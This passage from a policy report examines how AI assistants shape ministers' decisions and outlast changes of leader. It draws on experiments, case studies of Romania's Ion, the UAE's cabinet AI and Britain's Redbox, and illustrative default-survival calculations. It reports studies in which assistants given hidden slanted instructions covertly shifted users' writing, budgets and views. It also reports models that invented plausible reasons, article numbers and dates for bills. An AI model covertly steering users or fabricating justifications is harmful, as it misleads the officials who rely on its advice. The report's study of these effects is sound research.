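A change might also survive because someone who remembers the reasons for it is still there to defend it. In the summary of a draft of *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2022) wrote that features of the city had some impact, "especially the retention of the original staff member". The published summary leaves this out and says that key city features do not strongly predict adoption.

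Cities adopted 33% of the nudges when at least one of the original staff still worked in the department, and 19% when all of them had left. A difference that large would arise by chance about one time in eight. In the published analysis, keeping a staff member was associated with a 13-point rise in adoption (standard error 8) when the researchers controlled only for features of the city. The estimate fell to 7 points (standard error 8) when they also controlled for the strength of the evidence and the trial's design, and to zero (standard error 11) when they compared trials within the same city. Part of the raw difference probably arose because trials whose staff had stayed were also more likely to involve existing letters.

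These estimates are too imprecise to show that staff don't matter. The middle estimate is compatible with a true effect of 20 points. But the cities did adopt five nudges even though everyone named on the trial had left the department. In those cases the text had become part of the institutional memory, whether or not anyone there could still explain it. The study looked at staff, not mayors, so it provides no direct evidence about what happens when a leader leaves.

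### What an assistant adds to a form

People wrote the cities' letters, so applying these findings to text drafted by an AI assistant is an inference. Suppose the assistant in the transport department rewords the letter that goes to bus operators every March. An official already has the job of sending it, so next year's letter will probably have the new wording too. Suppose the assistant also drafts a new annual report on villages that have lost their buses. The minister may like the report much more than the letter, but it could easily disappear when she leaves. If the cities are a guide, an assistant's lasting influence is more likely to come from sentences in standard forms than from work a minister would remember requesting.

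Changes to an existing form therefore tend to last, and can do so without having been shown to work. Cities adopted nearly half of the changes to existing letters that had produced no significant improvement. Some of these may have helped a little, or staff may have found them clearer. But the cities had trial results, and they were twice as likely to adopt a change to an existing letter when the results were good. A ministry that accepts an assistant's new wording without a trial has no such results to go on.

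AI systems could change this pattern in two opposite ways. The cities had already written their new letters but lacked someone to send them, so faster drafting would not have saved the letters. An assistant with permission to send messages on a schedule would remove that obstacle, so new communications might last as well as old ones. But an assistant can also redraft every template in a department in an afternoon, which makes it easier for a new minister to replace what she inherits.

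Peterson (2026) uses a mathematical model in *AI Governance under Political Turnover* to argue that governments may find AI-run procedures hard to undo, and that these procedures can serve the aims of a successor who did not choose them.

### A hundred inherited defaults

A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how long such text could survive. Suppose a department has 100 defaults, such as standard paragraphs, the order of options in a form, and rules about what happens if nobody replies. Each new leader has time to review 10 of them, picked at random, and changes half of those. On average, each leader replaces 5% of the remaining original defaults, so after five leaders about 77 are left (100 × 0.95⁵ ≈ 77).

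If each leader reviews a share *r* of the defaults and changes a share *c* of those, the fraction left after *n* leaders is (1 − *rc*)ⁿ. Keeping *c* at one half and varying the number reviewed gives the following:

| Defaults each leader reviews | Left after 1 leader | Left after 5 leaders | Left after 10 leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99 | 95 | 90 |
| 10 | 95 | 77 | 60 |
| 30 | 85 | 44 | 20 |
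| 50 | 75 | 24 | 6 |

If each leader reviews 10 defaults, replacing half of all the defaults takes between 13 and 14 leaders. At the average tenure of a British secretary of state, that would take nearly thirty years. But a single thorough leader makes a big difference. If four of the five leaders review 10 defaults each and one reviews 50, only 61 of the original defaults remain.

Real leaders review what they care about or what has gone wrong, rather than choosing at random. Suppose 20 of the defaults are prominent and 80 are obscure, and each leader reviews 8 of the prominent ones and 2 of the obscure ones. After five leaders, about 7 of the 20 prominent defaults remain, along with 75 of the 80 obscure ones. The total is not much higher than if leaders chose at random, but nearly all the surviving defaults are ones that leaders seldom review. This calculation leaves out any changes officials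 may make to obscure defaults on their own initiative.

### Lasting influence and growing influence

Suppose an assistant wrote all 100 defaults before the first leader arrived and has written nothing since. Its text would still shape decisions under the fifth leader, long after anyone remembered where it came from, but each leader would inherit less of it than the one before. This is persistence, the opposite of accumulation as defined earlier, because the assistant's influence shrinks with every change of leader. Less scrutiny would slow this loss but could not reverse it. If the first leader reviewed 10 defaults, the second 8, and so on down to 2 for the fifth, then 86 of the originals would survive instead of 77.

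The assistant's influence grows only if it keeps adding text. Suppose instead that officials wrote all 100 defaults, and that the assistant drafts every replacement from the first leader onwards. It has written 5 defaults after one leader and 23 after five. More active leaders now speed this up. If each leader reviews 30 defaults instead of 10, the assistant has written 56 after five leaders. A minister who orders a clear-out of old forms might replace her predecessor's assumptions with the assistant's.

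Even this counts only text, and the assistant may write something without changing any decision, as with the bus grant paper. Suppose one in five of its replacements leads to decisions that would otherwise have been different. The number of defaults through which it influences decisions then rises from one under the first leader to between four and five under the fifth. Its influence still accumulates, but much less than the amount of text suggests. The changes also may not consistently favour one outcome. If one model's drafts favoured renewing grants and its replacement's favoured ending them, the assistant would keep changing decisions without steadily benefiting anyone.

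The assistant could also create new defaults, such as the line that would renew the bus grant unless the minister objected. If it added 10 per term and nobody deleted any, the department would go from 100 defaults to 150 after five leaders. If each leader had time to review 10, the share reviewed would fall from one in ten under the first leader to one in fifteen under the sixth.

The Pentagon's removal of Claude in 2026 helps show the cost of replacing a model. Even after a replacement, all these defaults would remain, and the department would have to assign someone to go through its forms separately.

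## Experiments on how AI advice changes decisions

The last calculation about inherited defaults assumed that one in five of an assistant's replacements would change a decision. Researchers can test assumptions like this in experiments by randomly assigning people to different advisers and comparing the groups' decisions. That comparison was impossible for Hankey because he served one government at a time.

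### Writing with an assistant that takes a side

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third of them wrote alone. The rest had an assistant, built on the language model GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made it argue for social media in one group and against it in the other. Independent judges then labelled the opinion in each sentence.

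People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue that it was good for society. The assistant hostile to social media had an equally large effect in the other direction. On a scale from −1 (bad) to 1 (good), each assistant moved the average post by about 0.29, or half a standard deviation (*d* = 0.5). Participants' opinions shifted less than their writing. In a survey after the task, 45% of people with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone, an effect of about *d* = 0.2.

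Some participants probably accepted suggestions just to finish sooner. Those who took less than 160 seconds moved by 0.38 points, and those who took four to six minutes moved by 0.20. An official with a deadline might also be swayed more, though participants chose their own pace, and the quick ones may have cared less about the subject. Few participants noticed the assistant's slant. Even when it contradicted their own views, only 30% said its suggestions were unbalanced.

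Researchers from the same group at Cornell University published a follow-up in 2026. PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* reported that attitudes shifted by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, more than when people read a fixed list of arguments. So the arguments may explain only part of the effect, and writing with them may explain the rest.

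Both experiments used assistants with instructions to take a side, which a ministry's assistant would not normally have. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) tested assistants without such instructions. In the main study, 1,501 British adults each gave their opinion on three political proposals as a rating, a list of reasons and a full paragraph. One of three AI models then used the rating, the list or the paragraph to generate a new paragraph, which the writer could edit until it reflected their opinion. The study compared each writer's own paragraph with the AI-assisted one.

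Writers edited the AI paragraph only 23% of the time, mostly with small changes, and preferred it to their own in 63% of cases. But readers who didn't know which paragraphs were AI-assisted judged the writers of those paragraphs to be more extreme in their opinions (by 4.5 points on a 100-point scale) and more confident (by 7.8 points). The distortion was smaller, but didn't disappear, when the model was given the writer's whole paragraph. In a separate test with 7,996 readers, AI-assisted paragraphs moved opinions 1.4 points more than human ones.

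A minister needs to know how sure her officials are, so the extra confidence may matter more to her than the extra persuasion. If unsure officials run a hesitant draft through an assistant, she may get firm advice. The officials' chance to edit the assistant's version is weak reassurance, although officials who must defend a paper to colleagues would probably edit more than the paid volunteers did.

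### When warnings work

To test warnings, Röttger and colleagues recruited 669 new writers and showed some of them a pop-up message saying, for example, that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. The warned writers edited no more often than the others and liked the AI version about as much. In the Cornell follow-up, warnings before or after the task did not reduce the shift in attitudes either.

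Other experiments did reduce the influence of AI systems. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that people rated a model as less persuasive when they had reason to think it politically biased (*d* = −0.31). In the three experiments in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants judged from pictures of tissue samples whether a patient had a disease, 60 times with an AI system's advice and then 25 times without it. A message about the risk of errors made them less likely to adopt the system's mistakes.

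The tissue task had a right answer that people could look for in the picture, so a warning gave them a reason to look harder, whereas someone writing about social media has no comparable answer to check. If this explains the difference, a warning on a ministry's assistant might help officials catch a wrong figure in the bus grant paper but do little about a slant towards renewal.

Changing the software worked better than warning the writer. Röttger and colleagues had a model generate several drafts and used a second program to pick the one closest to the writer's stance. This cut the exaggeration of people's opinions by about 55%, while instructing the model to preserve the writer's stance made no clear difference. But selecting drafts this way also reduced the share of cases in which writers preferred the AI version from 59% to 49%, so a supplier who wants satisfied users has little reason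 to fix the problem unless the customer asks.

### A mayor's budget

*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tested decisions rather than written opinions, using a task closer to a minister's work. The researchers asked 299 Americans, half of them Democrats and half Republicans, to act as a city's mayor. Each participant divided spare money among education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans, discussed the plan in a chat with an AI model, and then made a final choice. The researchers randomly assigned each participant a model with hidden liberal or conservative instructions, or a neutral one.

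The largest changes were among people whose model was slanted against their politics. The *p* column gives the probability of a difference from the neutral group at least as large as the one observed if the slant had no effect.

| Participants and model | Budget area | Average change in share, in points (95% interval) | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats, conservative model | Education | −5.7 (−9.0 to −2.4) | Below 0.01 |
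| | Welfare | −2.7 (−4.7 to −0.8) | 0.08 |
| | Safety | +3.0 (0.8 to 5.2) | 0.13 |
| | Veterans | +5.5 (3.0 to 8.0) | Below 0.01 |
| Republicans, liberal model | Education | +5.0 (2.6 to 7.4) | 0.03 |
| | Welfare | +3.4 (1.7 to 5.2) | 0.06 |
| | Safety | −6.6 (−9.3 to −3.9) | Below 0.01 |
| | Veterans | −1.8 (−4.4 to 0.7) | 0.60 |

Each change is the difference between a person's first and final plans, so it includes whatever they would have changed after talking to any model. Democrats gave public safety 3.0 points more after using the conservative model, but the difference from the neutral group could easily be chance. The effect of the slant is therefore clearest in education, in veterans' services for Democrats, and in public safety for Republicans.

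About 54% of the people who used a slanted model recognised that it was biased. Recognising the bias made no detectable difference to how far they moved, though the groups were small. People who said they knew more than average about AI moved slightly less in some comparisons, but this is only a correlation.

In a second task, the same participants gave their opinions on obscure subjects, such as a 1900 law on wildlife trade, before and after asking a model about them. Even the neutral model moved supporters of both parties in a liberal direction on subjects that liberals usually favour. So an assistant can influence a minister without being slanted, and comparing a slanted assistant with a neutral one will not measure this influence.

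The result on obscure subjects fits the earlier guess that leaders defer most on matters they have never thought about, but doesn't establish it. People who knew nothing about a subject shifted their opinions much as everyone else did, and Fisher and colleagues did not compare obscure subjects with ones people cared about.

### Two accurate briefs

Fisher and colleagues also examined how the models had changed people's minds. All three used much the same persuasion techniques, such as appeals to values and to authority. They differed in *framing*, meaning which aspects of the question their responses covered. The conservative model's responses focused more on safety and veterans' sacrifices, and the liberal model's more on fairness and vulnerable residents.

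A briefing paper can do this without a single false statement. Suppose the rural bus grant costs £12 million a year, out of £1.5 billion for local transport. Passengers made 1.5 million journeys on the funded buses last year, compared with 2 million five years ago. Forty villages have no other public transport. One county has replaced its buses with minibuses that people book by phone, which cost £6 a journey. From these invented facts, an assistant could draft this:

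> The grant keeps buses running to 40 villages with no other public transport. It costs £12 million a year, less than 1% of spending on local transport, and supported 1.5 million journeys last year. You could renew it for one year, renew it for three years, or let it end on 31 March.

Or it could draft this:

> Use of grant-funded buses has fallen by a quarter in five years, and each journey now costs £8 in subsidy. One county's bookable minibuses cost £6. You could let the grant end on 31 March and help councils set up minibuses, renew it for one year while they prepare, or renew it for three years.

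Both drafts would pass a fact-check. £12 million looks small as a share of the transport budget but large as £8 a journey (£12 million ÷ 1.5 million journeys). Each draft also puts a different option first, and Jakesch and colleagues note that earlier research found the order of options affects what people do.

The omissions probably matter most. A minister who reads the first draft won't learn that fewer people use the buses or that minibuses exist. The second draft leaves out the 40 villages. She can't learn from either draft whether the minibuses reached anywhere as remote as those villages, which is what she would most need to know before choosing minibuses.

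The new minister's predecessor had visited the villages and would have noticed that the second draft didn't mention them, much as Roosevelt would have noticed the omission in the letter to Truman. The new minister depends on an official to tell her about the villages, and the official may have read only the assistant's draft.

### Officials judging cases

The volunteers in these experiments had no professional training for the decisions they made. Researchers have also tested whether officials rely too much on an algorithm's advice, a tendency known as *automation bias*. The opposite mistake, rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine, is called *algorithm aversion*.

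In an early set of experiments in the Netherlands, participants saw a prediction that a teacher would perform badly, along with other evidence that contradicted it. Some believed the prediction came from an algorithm, and others believed it came from a human expert. Members of the public followed the algorithm no more than they followed the expert. But they were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher was from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether they believed it came from the algorithm or the expert.

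The researchers repeated the test with more than 1,300 Dutch civil servants. They again found no automation bias, and this time the teacher's ethnicity made no clear difference. They suggested that officials had become more careful after a recent scandal in which the tax authority used an algorithm with discriminatory results and wrongly accused thousands of families of benefit fraud. That is plausible, but the experiment couldn't test it without a comparison group of officials who were unaware of the scandal.

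*'Just like I thought'* describes an experiment in which Dutch police officers received advice from a realistic mock-up of a system that recommends where to police. Officers trusted and followed the advice when it matched their own judgement, and explaining the advice did not increase their trust. Advice that only confirms what an officer already thought has little influence on the decision, though it may make the officer harder to argue with afterwards.

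Professional training might help people judge when to trust advice. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public in nine countries. Each person tried to identify a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets showed less automation bias and less algorithm aversion than the public. But the cadets were students who volunteered for a small amount of course credit, and the public had taken the test earlier, when people had less experience of AI. Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove that training made the difference.

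These tasks resemble a caseworker's job more than a minister's, because they involve judging one teacher or one target on evidence that can show the advice to be wrong. A minister usually chooses between options that different people value differently. *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context*, a 2025 field experiment, didn't test that kind of choice. It gave AI tools to working public-sector staff for tasks with documents and data, not for choosing policies.

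No known trial from 2025 or 2026 randomly assigned AI advice to serving ministers or legislators and tracked their decisions, though a government may have run one privately. The evidence on policy choices so far comes from volunteers, while studies of officials cover other kinds of work.

### What models recommend when asked for policy

An assistant's influence also depends on how far its recommendations differ from what the minister's officials would have suggested anyway.

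Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, asked four models to divide Spain's and Germany's social budgets among 12 areas. They described each country's problems and ran each request six times, which gave 48 budgets. They compared the budgets with the approximate shares that European countries actually spend.

The models gave pensions an average of 15.3% in Spain and 14.1% in Germany, where the real share is 40% to 45%. They gave housing about 8.7% in Spain, compared with a real 2% or so. The researchers suggest that the models reflect public discussion, such as talk of the housing crisis, more than what governments have committed to pay for.

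Part of the pensions gap comes from how the comparison was made. The models had to fund education, justice and the environment, among other things, but the real shares leave almost nothing for these. A fairer comparison covers only the five areas for which the researchers give both figures: pensions, health, family, employment and housing. Of the money for those five, the models gave pensions roughly 26%, while the real share is about 49%. The pensions gap then shrinks from a factor of nearly three to about two, but the excess for housing grows.

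The researchers asked for a proposal, not an estimate of current spending, so a budget that differs from the present one isn't necessarily wrong. But a government can't halve its pension payments next year, because it has promised them to people who have already retired. A minister who received a proposal to do so would need to know this or have an official who did.

The models' advice also differed. In Spain, the average share for pensions ranged from 7.9% with OpenAI's GPT-4o to 25.6% with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. A department that replaced one with the other could get very different advice on pensions, though the advice would still lean towards housing.

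Earlier tests of political leanings mostly gave models questionnaires written for people. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán cite David Rozado, who found in 2024 that models trained with human feedback leaned left on such tests. More realistic requests give less clear-cut results. Before Sweden's 2026 election, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, had six newer models carry out 77 kinds of writing task on 107 policy proposals, each with neutral, positive and negative wording, producing 148,302 texts.

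The models' positions depended on the issue and on the kind of text requested. ChatGPT more often gave neutral or ambivalent answers, and Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, differed most from the others on migration, crime and gender. All six were closest to the Social Democrats, but their distances from the different parties varied so little that this could be due to chance. The transport minister would therefore learn little about how her assistant handles bus policy from a general label such as "left-leaning".

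The new minister first asked her assistant why the bus grant is set at its current level. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (Lucau and Voicu, 2026) tested a similar task with 15 Romanian bills. The researchers gave six models the content of each bill and asked them to write the official memorandum explaining the reasons for it. Another AI model then scored each of the 450 answers from 1 to 5 for how close it came to the real memorandum.

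The three best models averaged above 4.6. Scores were highest for procedural changes and bills that put European Union directives into national law, which follow familiar patterns. They were lowest for politically unusual proposals, such as one that set aside money for a particular religious institution. For these, the models gave plausible reasons unrelated to the actual ones. Some answers made the right kinds of argument but supported them with invented article numbers or wrong dates.

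The scores are a rough guide, since the judging model favoured longer answers and never gave less than 3. No human readers took part, so the experiment can't show whether a legislator would have believed the invented reasons. An assistant that can search the department's files should do better than a model working from the bill alone. But it could still invent a reason when the files don't record the real one, for instance because the last minister agreed the level of the grant in an informal conversation. The only people who could tell that the answer was wrong might have left.

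### One session and years of use

Most of these experiments lasted for a single session. The effects would probably be weaker in a ministry, because officials have reputations to protect, colleagues read their drafts, the finance ministry has its own figures, and newspapers and opposition parties look for mistakes. The experimenters also gave some assistants a much stronger slant than a government would knowingly accept. Jakesch and colleagues deliberately chose a strong slant to find out what was possible.

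Other differences could make the effects larger. An official may use an assistant for hundreds of papers, often in a hurry, and colleagues who might have objected may be using the same one. A weak slant may also be harder to notice. *Reactive Writers* (2026) argues that writers take in suggestions the same way whether the bias is explicit or implicit, though the assistant it studied took a definite side.

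One experiment gives a rough idea of how often AI advice changes people's answers. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged 300 times whether a group of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw an AI system's answer and could change their own. They changed their answer in about 33% of the cases where the system disagreed with them, and almost never where it agreed.

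The share of decisions that advice changes is therefore roughly the share on which the adviser disagrees, multiplied by how often the person then gives way. At a switching rate of 33%, an assistant would have to disagree with a minister on about 60% of papers to change one in five (0.6 × 0.33 ≈ 0.2), which makes the earlier assumption look high. But the 33% rate may not apply to ministers deciding on grants. The participants were judging faces, and they had made up their minds before they saw the advice, whereas a minister often reads the draft before forming a view.

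Participants in that experiment also became more biased themselves after repeated contact with a biased system. This is some evidence that influence can grow with use, at least over a few hundred quick judgements. Reliability might also increase influence. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. An assistant that is right for months could therefore leave officials less prepared for its mistakes.

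Few trials are set up to detect such changes. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, most of them in medicine, and found that only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes as they get used to it. They propose separating several effects, which invented numbers can illustrate. Suppose researchers count how many of every 100 grant papers recommend renewal in the twelfth month of a trial:

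| Officials' experience with the assistant | Papers recommending renewal |
|---|---|
| Never had it | 50 |
| Got it for the first time this month | 56 |
| Had it all year | 62 |
| Had it all year, lost it this month | 53 |

The *immediate effect* is 56 − 50 = 6 papers. The *habituation effect*, which comes from getting used to the assistant, is 62 − 56 = 6 papers, so the total effect is 12. The last row shows the effect that remains after the assistant is removed, 53 − 50 = 3 papers, which Wang and Baiocchi call the *skilling effect*. The habituation effect can also be negative, as when doctors see so many computer alerts that they start to ignore them.

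Habituation happens within one person, so it is lost when a minister leaves. Her successor starts with only the immediate effect, so habituation alone would make an assistant's influence over ministers fall at each change of leader, not accumulate. The influence would accumulate if the immediate effect were larger for each new minister, which could happen if the officials who stayed had become used to the assistant and passed on more of its drafts unchanged. None of these experiments followed an assistant from one leader to the next, so none measured this.

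These experiments also provide little evidence about the effects of saved memory. Fisher and colleagues' volunteers talked to a model that had no notes from earlier conversations with them, whereas a ministry's assistant might keep notes on what the last minister preferred. Those notes could make its advice more useful to the next minister or bias it towards the last minister's choices. A department could get a first idea of their effect by requesting the same brief with and without the notes.

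## AI advisers in Romania, the United Arab Emirates and Britain

Romania and Britain have both changed prime ministers with AI advisers already in place, though no experiment has followed an AI assistant from one leader to the next. Romania's adviser had a title and a public launch, while British officials simply began using theirs at work. The United Arab Emirates has given an AI system a more formal position than either country has. The UAE's top leaders have not changed since, so any account of what a successor would do with the system is a prediction.

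### Ion

Nicolae Ciucă, then Romania's prime minister, opened a cabinet meeting on 1 March 2023 by introducing Ion, which he called his new honorary adviser. Ion was a program that greeted ministers in a synthetic voice from a tall, mirror-like screen. Its makers intended it to gather what Romanians wrote on social media, add messages submitted through a government website, and sort them to show what the public wanted. Sebastian Burduja, the minister for research and digitalisation, backed the project. Nicu Sebe, a computer scientist at the University of Trento in Italy, coordinated the researchers, and the Romanian company Humans.ai helped build it.

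Ion's job was therefore closer to opinion polling than to drafting advice, but Ion could still have influenced ministers by affecting which complaints reached them. People who post about politics are not a representative sample of a country. Elderly villagers who have lost their bus service, for example, probably post less than most people, so an adviser like Ion could leave out their complaints without anyone intending it.

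Ciucă resigned on 12 June, fifteen weeks after the launch, because the coalition parties had agreed to swap the post partway through the parliament. Marcel Ciolacu, a Social Democrat, replaced him, and Burduja moved to the energy ministry. Ion lost both of its political sponsors within days, although the coalition's two main parties stayed in power.

Ion then dropped out of public view. The government does not seem to have announced its closure, published an evaluation of it or released any of its reports, and no minister is known to have credited it with changing a decision. It probably had almost no influence. The change of prime minister may have ended the project, but it showed so few signs of use that it could easily have faded under Ciucă too. A leader's personal advisers normally leave when the leader does, so Ion would have stayed only if somebody in Ciolacu's government had wanted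 it.

### An advisory member of the UAE cabinet

On 20 June 2025 Mohammed bin Rashid, the UAE's prime minister and the ruler of Dubai, announced that a "National Artificial Intelligence System" would become an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026. It would also join the Ministerial Development Council and the boards of all federal bodies and government companies. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces government reshuffle*, the system's official mandate is to support decision-making, analyse decisions in real time, give technical advice and make policies more efficient.

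The following April, the government renamed its development council the Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development, with Mansour bin Zayed, a deputy prime minister, as chair. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid renames Ministerial Development Council*, the council reviews policies and legislation that federal bodies submit and makes recommendations to the cabinet. It also supervises a plan to move half of the government's sectors, services and operations to agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with little human direction) within two years. Some of those systems would make decisions themselves, so they would not be advisers as defined here.

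The National AI System could now advise on a federal transport agency's proposal three times, on the agency's board, at the ministerial council and in cabinet. Each body is supposed to catch what the previous one missed. If the same model advises all of them from the same instructions, it may miss the same thing every time, and the members could mistake its repeated approval for three separate opinions.

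In its announcements, the government did not identify the model or its supplier, or explain who writes the system's instructions, which papers it receives and whether members get its advice in writing. There also seems to be no published record comparing the system's advice with the cabinet's decisions. The system may have changed many decisions since January, or it may do little more than produce summaries that go unread.

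UAE ministers have a reason to be seen using AI, whatever they think of its advice. Middle East AI News' *UAE puts AI transformation at the heart of government*, a newsletter article written partly with AI, reports that the government will assess ministers and directors general on how quickly and well they adopt it. A minister might therefore worry about being seen to ignore the system's advice. But ministers could also satisfy such an assessment by using AI for routine services and ignoring it in cabinet.

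The UAE has had the same president since 2022 and the same prime minister since 2006, so no president or prime minister has yet inherited the system. Turnover will probably come first on the boards, where a new chair will inherit an AI system as an advisory member. The chair presumably cannot remove it, because the prime minister put it there. Formal status therefore seems to protect the system from people below the leader who granted it, but a new prime minister could end its membership with an announcement like the one that created it.

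By the time a successor takes office, though, the agentic systems may be handling half the government's work. The new leader could quickly remove the AI system from the cabinet but could still need years to reassign that work to people.

### Redbox under Sunak and Starmer

No AI system has a seat in Britain's Cabinet. The British government's best-known AI assistant was Redbox, named after the red cases in which ministers receive their papers. According to *Welcome to the i.AI*, the first blog post by the government's Incubator for AI, Redbox began as the idea of a civil servant who attended an event where programmers at 10 Downing Street built prototypes. The incubator published the post on 5 July 2024, the day Keir Starmer's Labour government replaced Rishi Sunak's Conservative one.

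Redbox survived that summer mainly because the incubator's staff stayed and the new ministers wanted AI in government as much as the old ones had. Its status and use mattered little. It had no formal position, and later that month the Department for Business and Trade's *Generative AI in government* (2024) described it as being at a very early stage. In early 2025 the new ministers made Redbox part of a set of tools called Humphrey. London Daily's *UK Government Introduces 'Humphrey' AI Tools to Enhance Civil Service Efficiency* traces the name to Sir Humphrey Appleby of the television comedy *Yes Minister*. Sir Humphrey is a permanent secretary who blocks his minister's ideas in most episodes.

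By February 2025, more than 2,000 people in the Cabinet Office, Downing Street and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) were using the AI tool Redbox, and about 150 more joined each week. Users gave it 7,000 documents that month. These figures come from DSIT's official record of the tool, *DSIT - Redbox*. Officials used it to summarise documents, redraft text and turn rough notes into sentences, and they could choose among models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

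Redbox kept hardly any institutional memory. Each official supplied their own documents, and the system stored the data for 30 days, during which even administrators could not read it. Its developers added as few standing instructions as possible, because detailed ones had made its answers confused. Redbox had models and users but only a little of the other parts of an assistant listed at the start of this report. Its drafts could influence a later minister if officials filed them elsewhere, but an official who lost access to Redbox would have lost very little.

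According to its publications page, *Insights*, the incubator announced in October 2025 that it was closing Redbox, which had served more than 6,000 officials. The government had built Redbox because departments had no access to Microsoft's Copilot or ChatGPT. Similar tools were later included in Microsoft packages that the government had already bought, according to Neowin's *UK government says AI has been successful so far*. The developers moved on to other projects. Starmer was prime minister throughout, so a change of leader did not cause the closure.

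### The copy that stayed

The trade department took a copy of Redbox's code in 2024 and developed it separately. In February 2025 about 200 people were in its trial, and around 50 used the tool each day. Unlike the central version, the department's tool saved a copy of every interaction in a secure store, which approved staff could ask to see. The developers also wanted small teams to share collections of documents. Both features let an organisation keep records or documents when people leave.

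The two departments described this closely related software very differently. According to the science department's record, Redbox was not integrated into any decision-making process, and users were responsible for what they did with its answers. The Department for Business and Trade's *DBT: Redbox* says that the tool's outputs "may influence and shape the decision-making process" through what they select and how they present it. The trade department's description is more accurate, because an official who reads a summary instead of a long report depends on what the summary includes, even if no software connects the summary to the decision.

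The trade department's version outlasted the original, and its developers renamed it DBT Assist. *From Redbox to DBT Assist* (Dennen and Chernbumroong, 2026) describes how the developers moved from a general chatbot to tools for particular jobs. One of these, the Submissions Checker, reviews papers before officials send them to ministers for a decision. A policy adviser praised it for challenging "the clarity of argument and evidence bases" and for preventing papers from being returned for correction.

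Such a tool would be useful for the rural bus grant paper, because it might flag that nobody had mentioned the villages. But officials may also learn to write for it, as Dutch parties do for the planning bureau. A new minister would then receive papers that had all met the same software's criteria for a good argument, with no earlier papers to compare them with.

Burnham's government replaced the trade department with a larger Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade in July 2026. DBT Assist continued there, still carrying the old department's initials because the renaming is unfinished, according to Apolitical's *DBT Assist*. On 28 September, the new department published *Redbox@DBT trial* (2026), its evaluation of the 2024–25 trial. The tool had changed its name, purpose and department in the eighteen months since the trial ended, so ministers considering whether to keep it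 were getting evidence about a rather different tool.

### What the trials measured

Copilot, the main replacement for Redbox, works inside Word, Outlook and other Microsoft programs. The Government Digital Service ran a trial with 20,000 staff from September to December 2024. The UK government reported that users saved an average of 26 minutes a day, by their own estimates. IDM's *UK Government Trial finds Copilot is a timesaver* adds that 82% of users would not want to go back to working without Copilot.

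Other departments got more modest results. At the work and pensions department, 3,549 staff took part in a six-month trial, and the evaluators also surveyed a comparison group (Department for Work and Pensions, *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial*, 2026). They estimated that Copilot saved 19 minutes a day, and 73% of users said their work improved (Markson, *Copilot trial*, 2026). The trade department gave out 1,000 licences and found small time savings on most tasks, especially writing. But scheduling and making images took longer with Copilot, and the evaluators found no evidence that the time saved had made staff more productive (Civil Service World, *Copilot*, 2025).

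None of these results measures influence over decisions, since an assistant can save an official half an hour without changing the advice. They are better evidence of how hard the assistant would be to remove. If 82% of staff would object to losing a tool, a minister who wants to withdraw it has to expect complaints and slower work, at least for a while. Removal also becomes harder as the tool reaches more of the organisation's records. When the tax authority began a large rollout in October 2025, its version of Copilot had access to users' documents, calendars and meeting transcripts (Think Digital Partners' *HMRC launches largest government Copilot rollout* (2025)).

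The incubator came closer to measuring influence when it evaluated Consult, another of the Humphrey tools. Consult sorts the public's replies to a government consultation into themes, which affects what ministers learn about public opinion. In a review of the water industry with over 50,000 responses, reviewers left Consult's suggested themes unchanged 64% to 69% of the time. In a consultation on disability benefits, 125 reviewers left them unchanged 73% of the time and spent an average of 19 seconds on each response.

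According to Neowin, the government also reported that Consult agreed with at least one of two expert groups on 83% of the water responses, while the groups agreed with each other on 55%. This comparison favours Consult because matching either of two groups is easier than matching a particular one. If a third group of people had agreed with each expert group 55% of the time, independently, it would have matched at least one of them about 80% of the time (1 − 0.45² ≈ 0.80). The 64% to 69% is a fairer comparison with the 55%, and it is still higher. But it may overstate agreement, because the reviewers were checking suggestions, and the experiments described earlier found that people often leave an AI system's text unchanged.

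In Scotland, reviewers analysed more than 2,000 responses on cosmetic procedures by hand, so results with and without Consult could be compared. The tool made little difference to which themes ranked highest, which is good evidence that it did not distort what Scottish ministers heard, at least in that consultation. A similar test could be run on an assistant that drafts advice, though two briefing papers are harder to compare than two ranked lists.

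Humphrey also includes Minute, which transcribes meetings. Think Digital Partners' *Why the UK government must harness private sector AI innovation* (2026) reports that Minute was the first AI tool used in a meeting chaired by a British prime minister. Software has thus taken on part of Hankey's job of recording what ministers agreed, though one such meeting does not show that the practice is routine.

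### When Burnham took over

Burnham changed the organisations around these tools much more visibly than the tools themselves. On his first day he abolished the science department, which included the incubator. In August, Ollie Ilott, a director general, became head of an AI Taskforce in a new Office for Prime Minister and Cabinet (Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026)). The incubator seems to have continued at least through the summer. Its website was still online on 2 September, and the *Site Map* included a blog post that was missing from a copy of its publications page archived in July. The website does not show how much anyone in government was still using Minute or Consult.

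| Tool or policy | What happened | Who decided | Prime minister |
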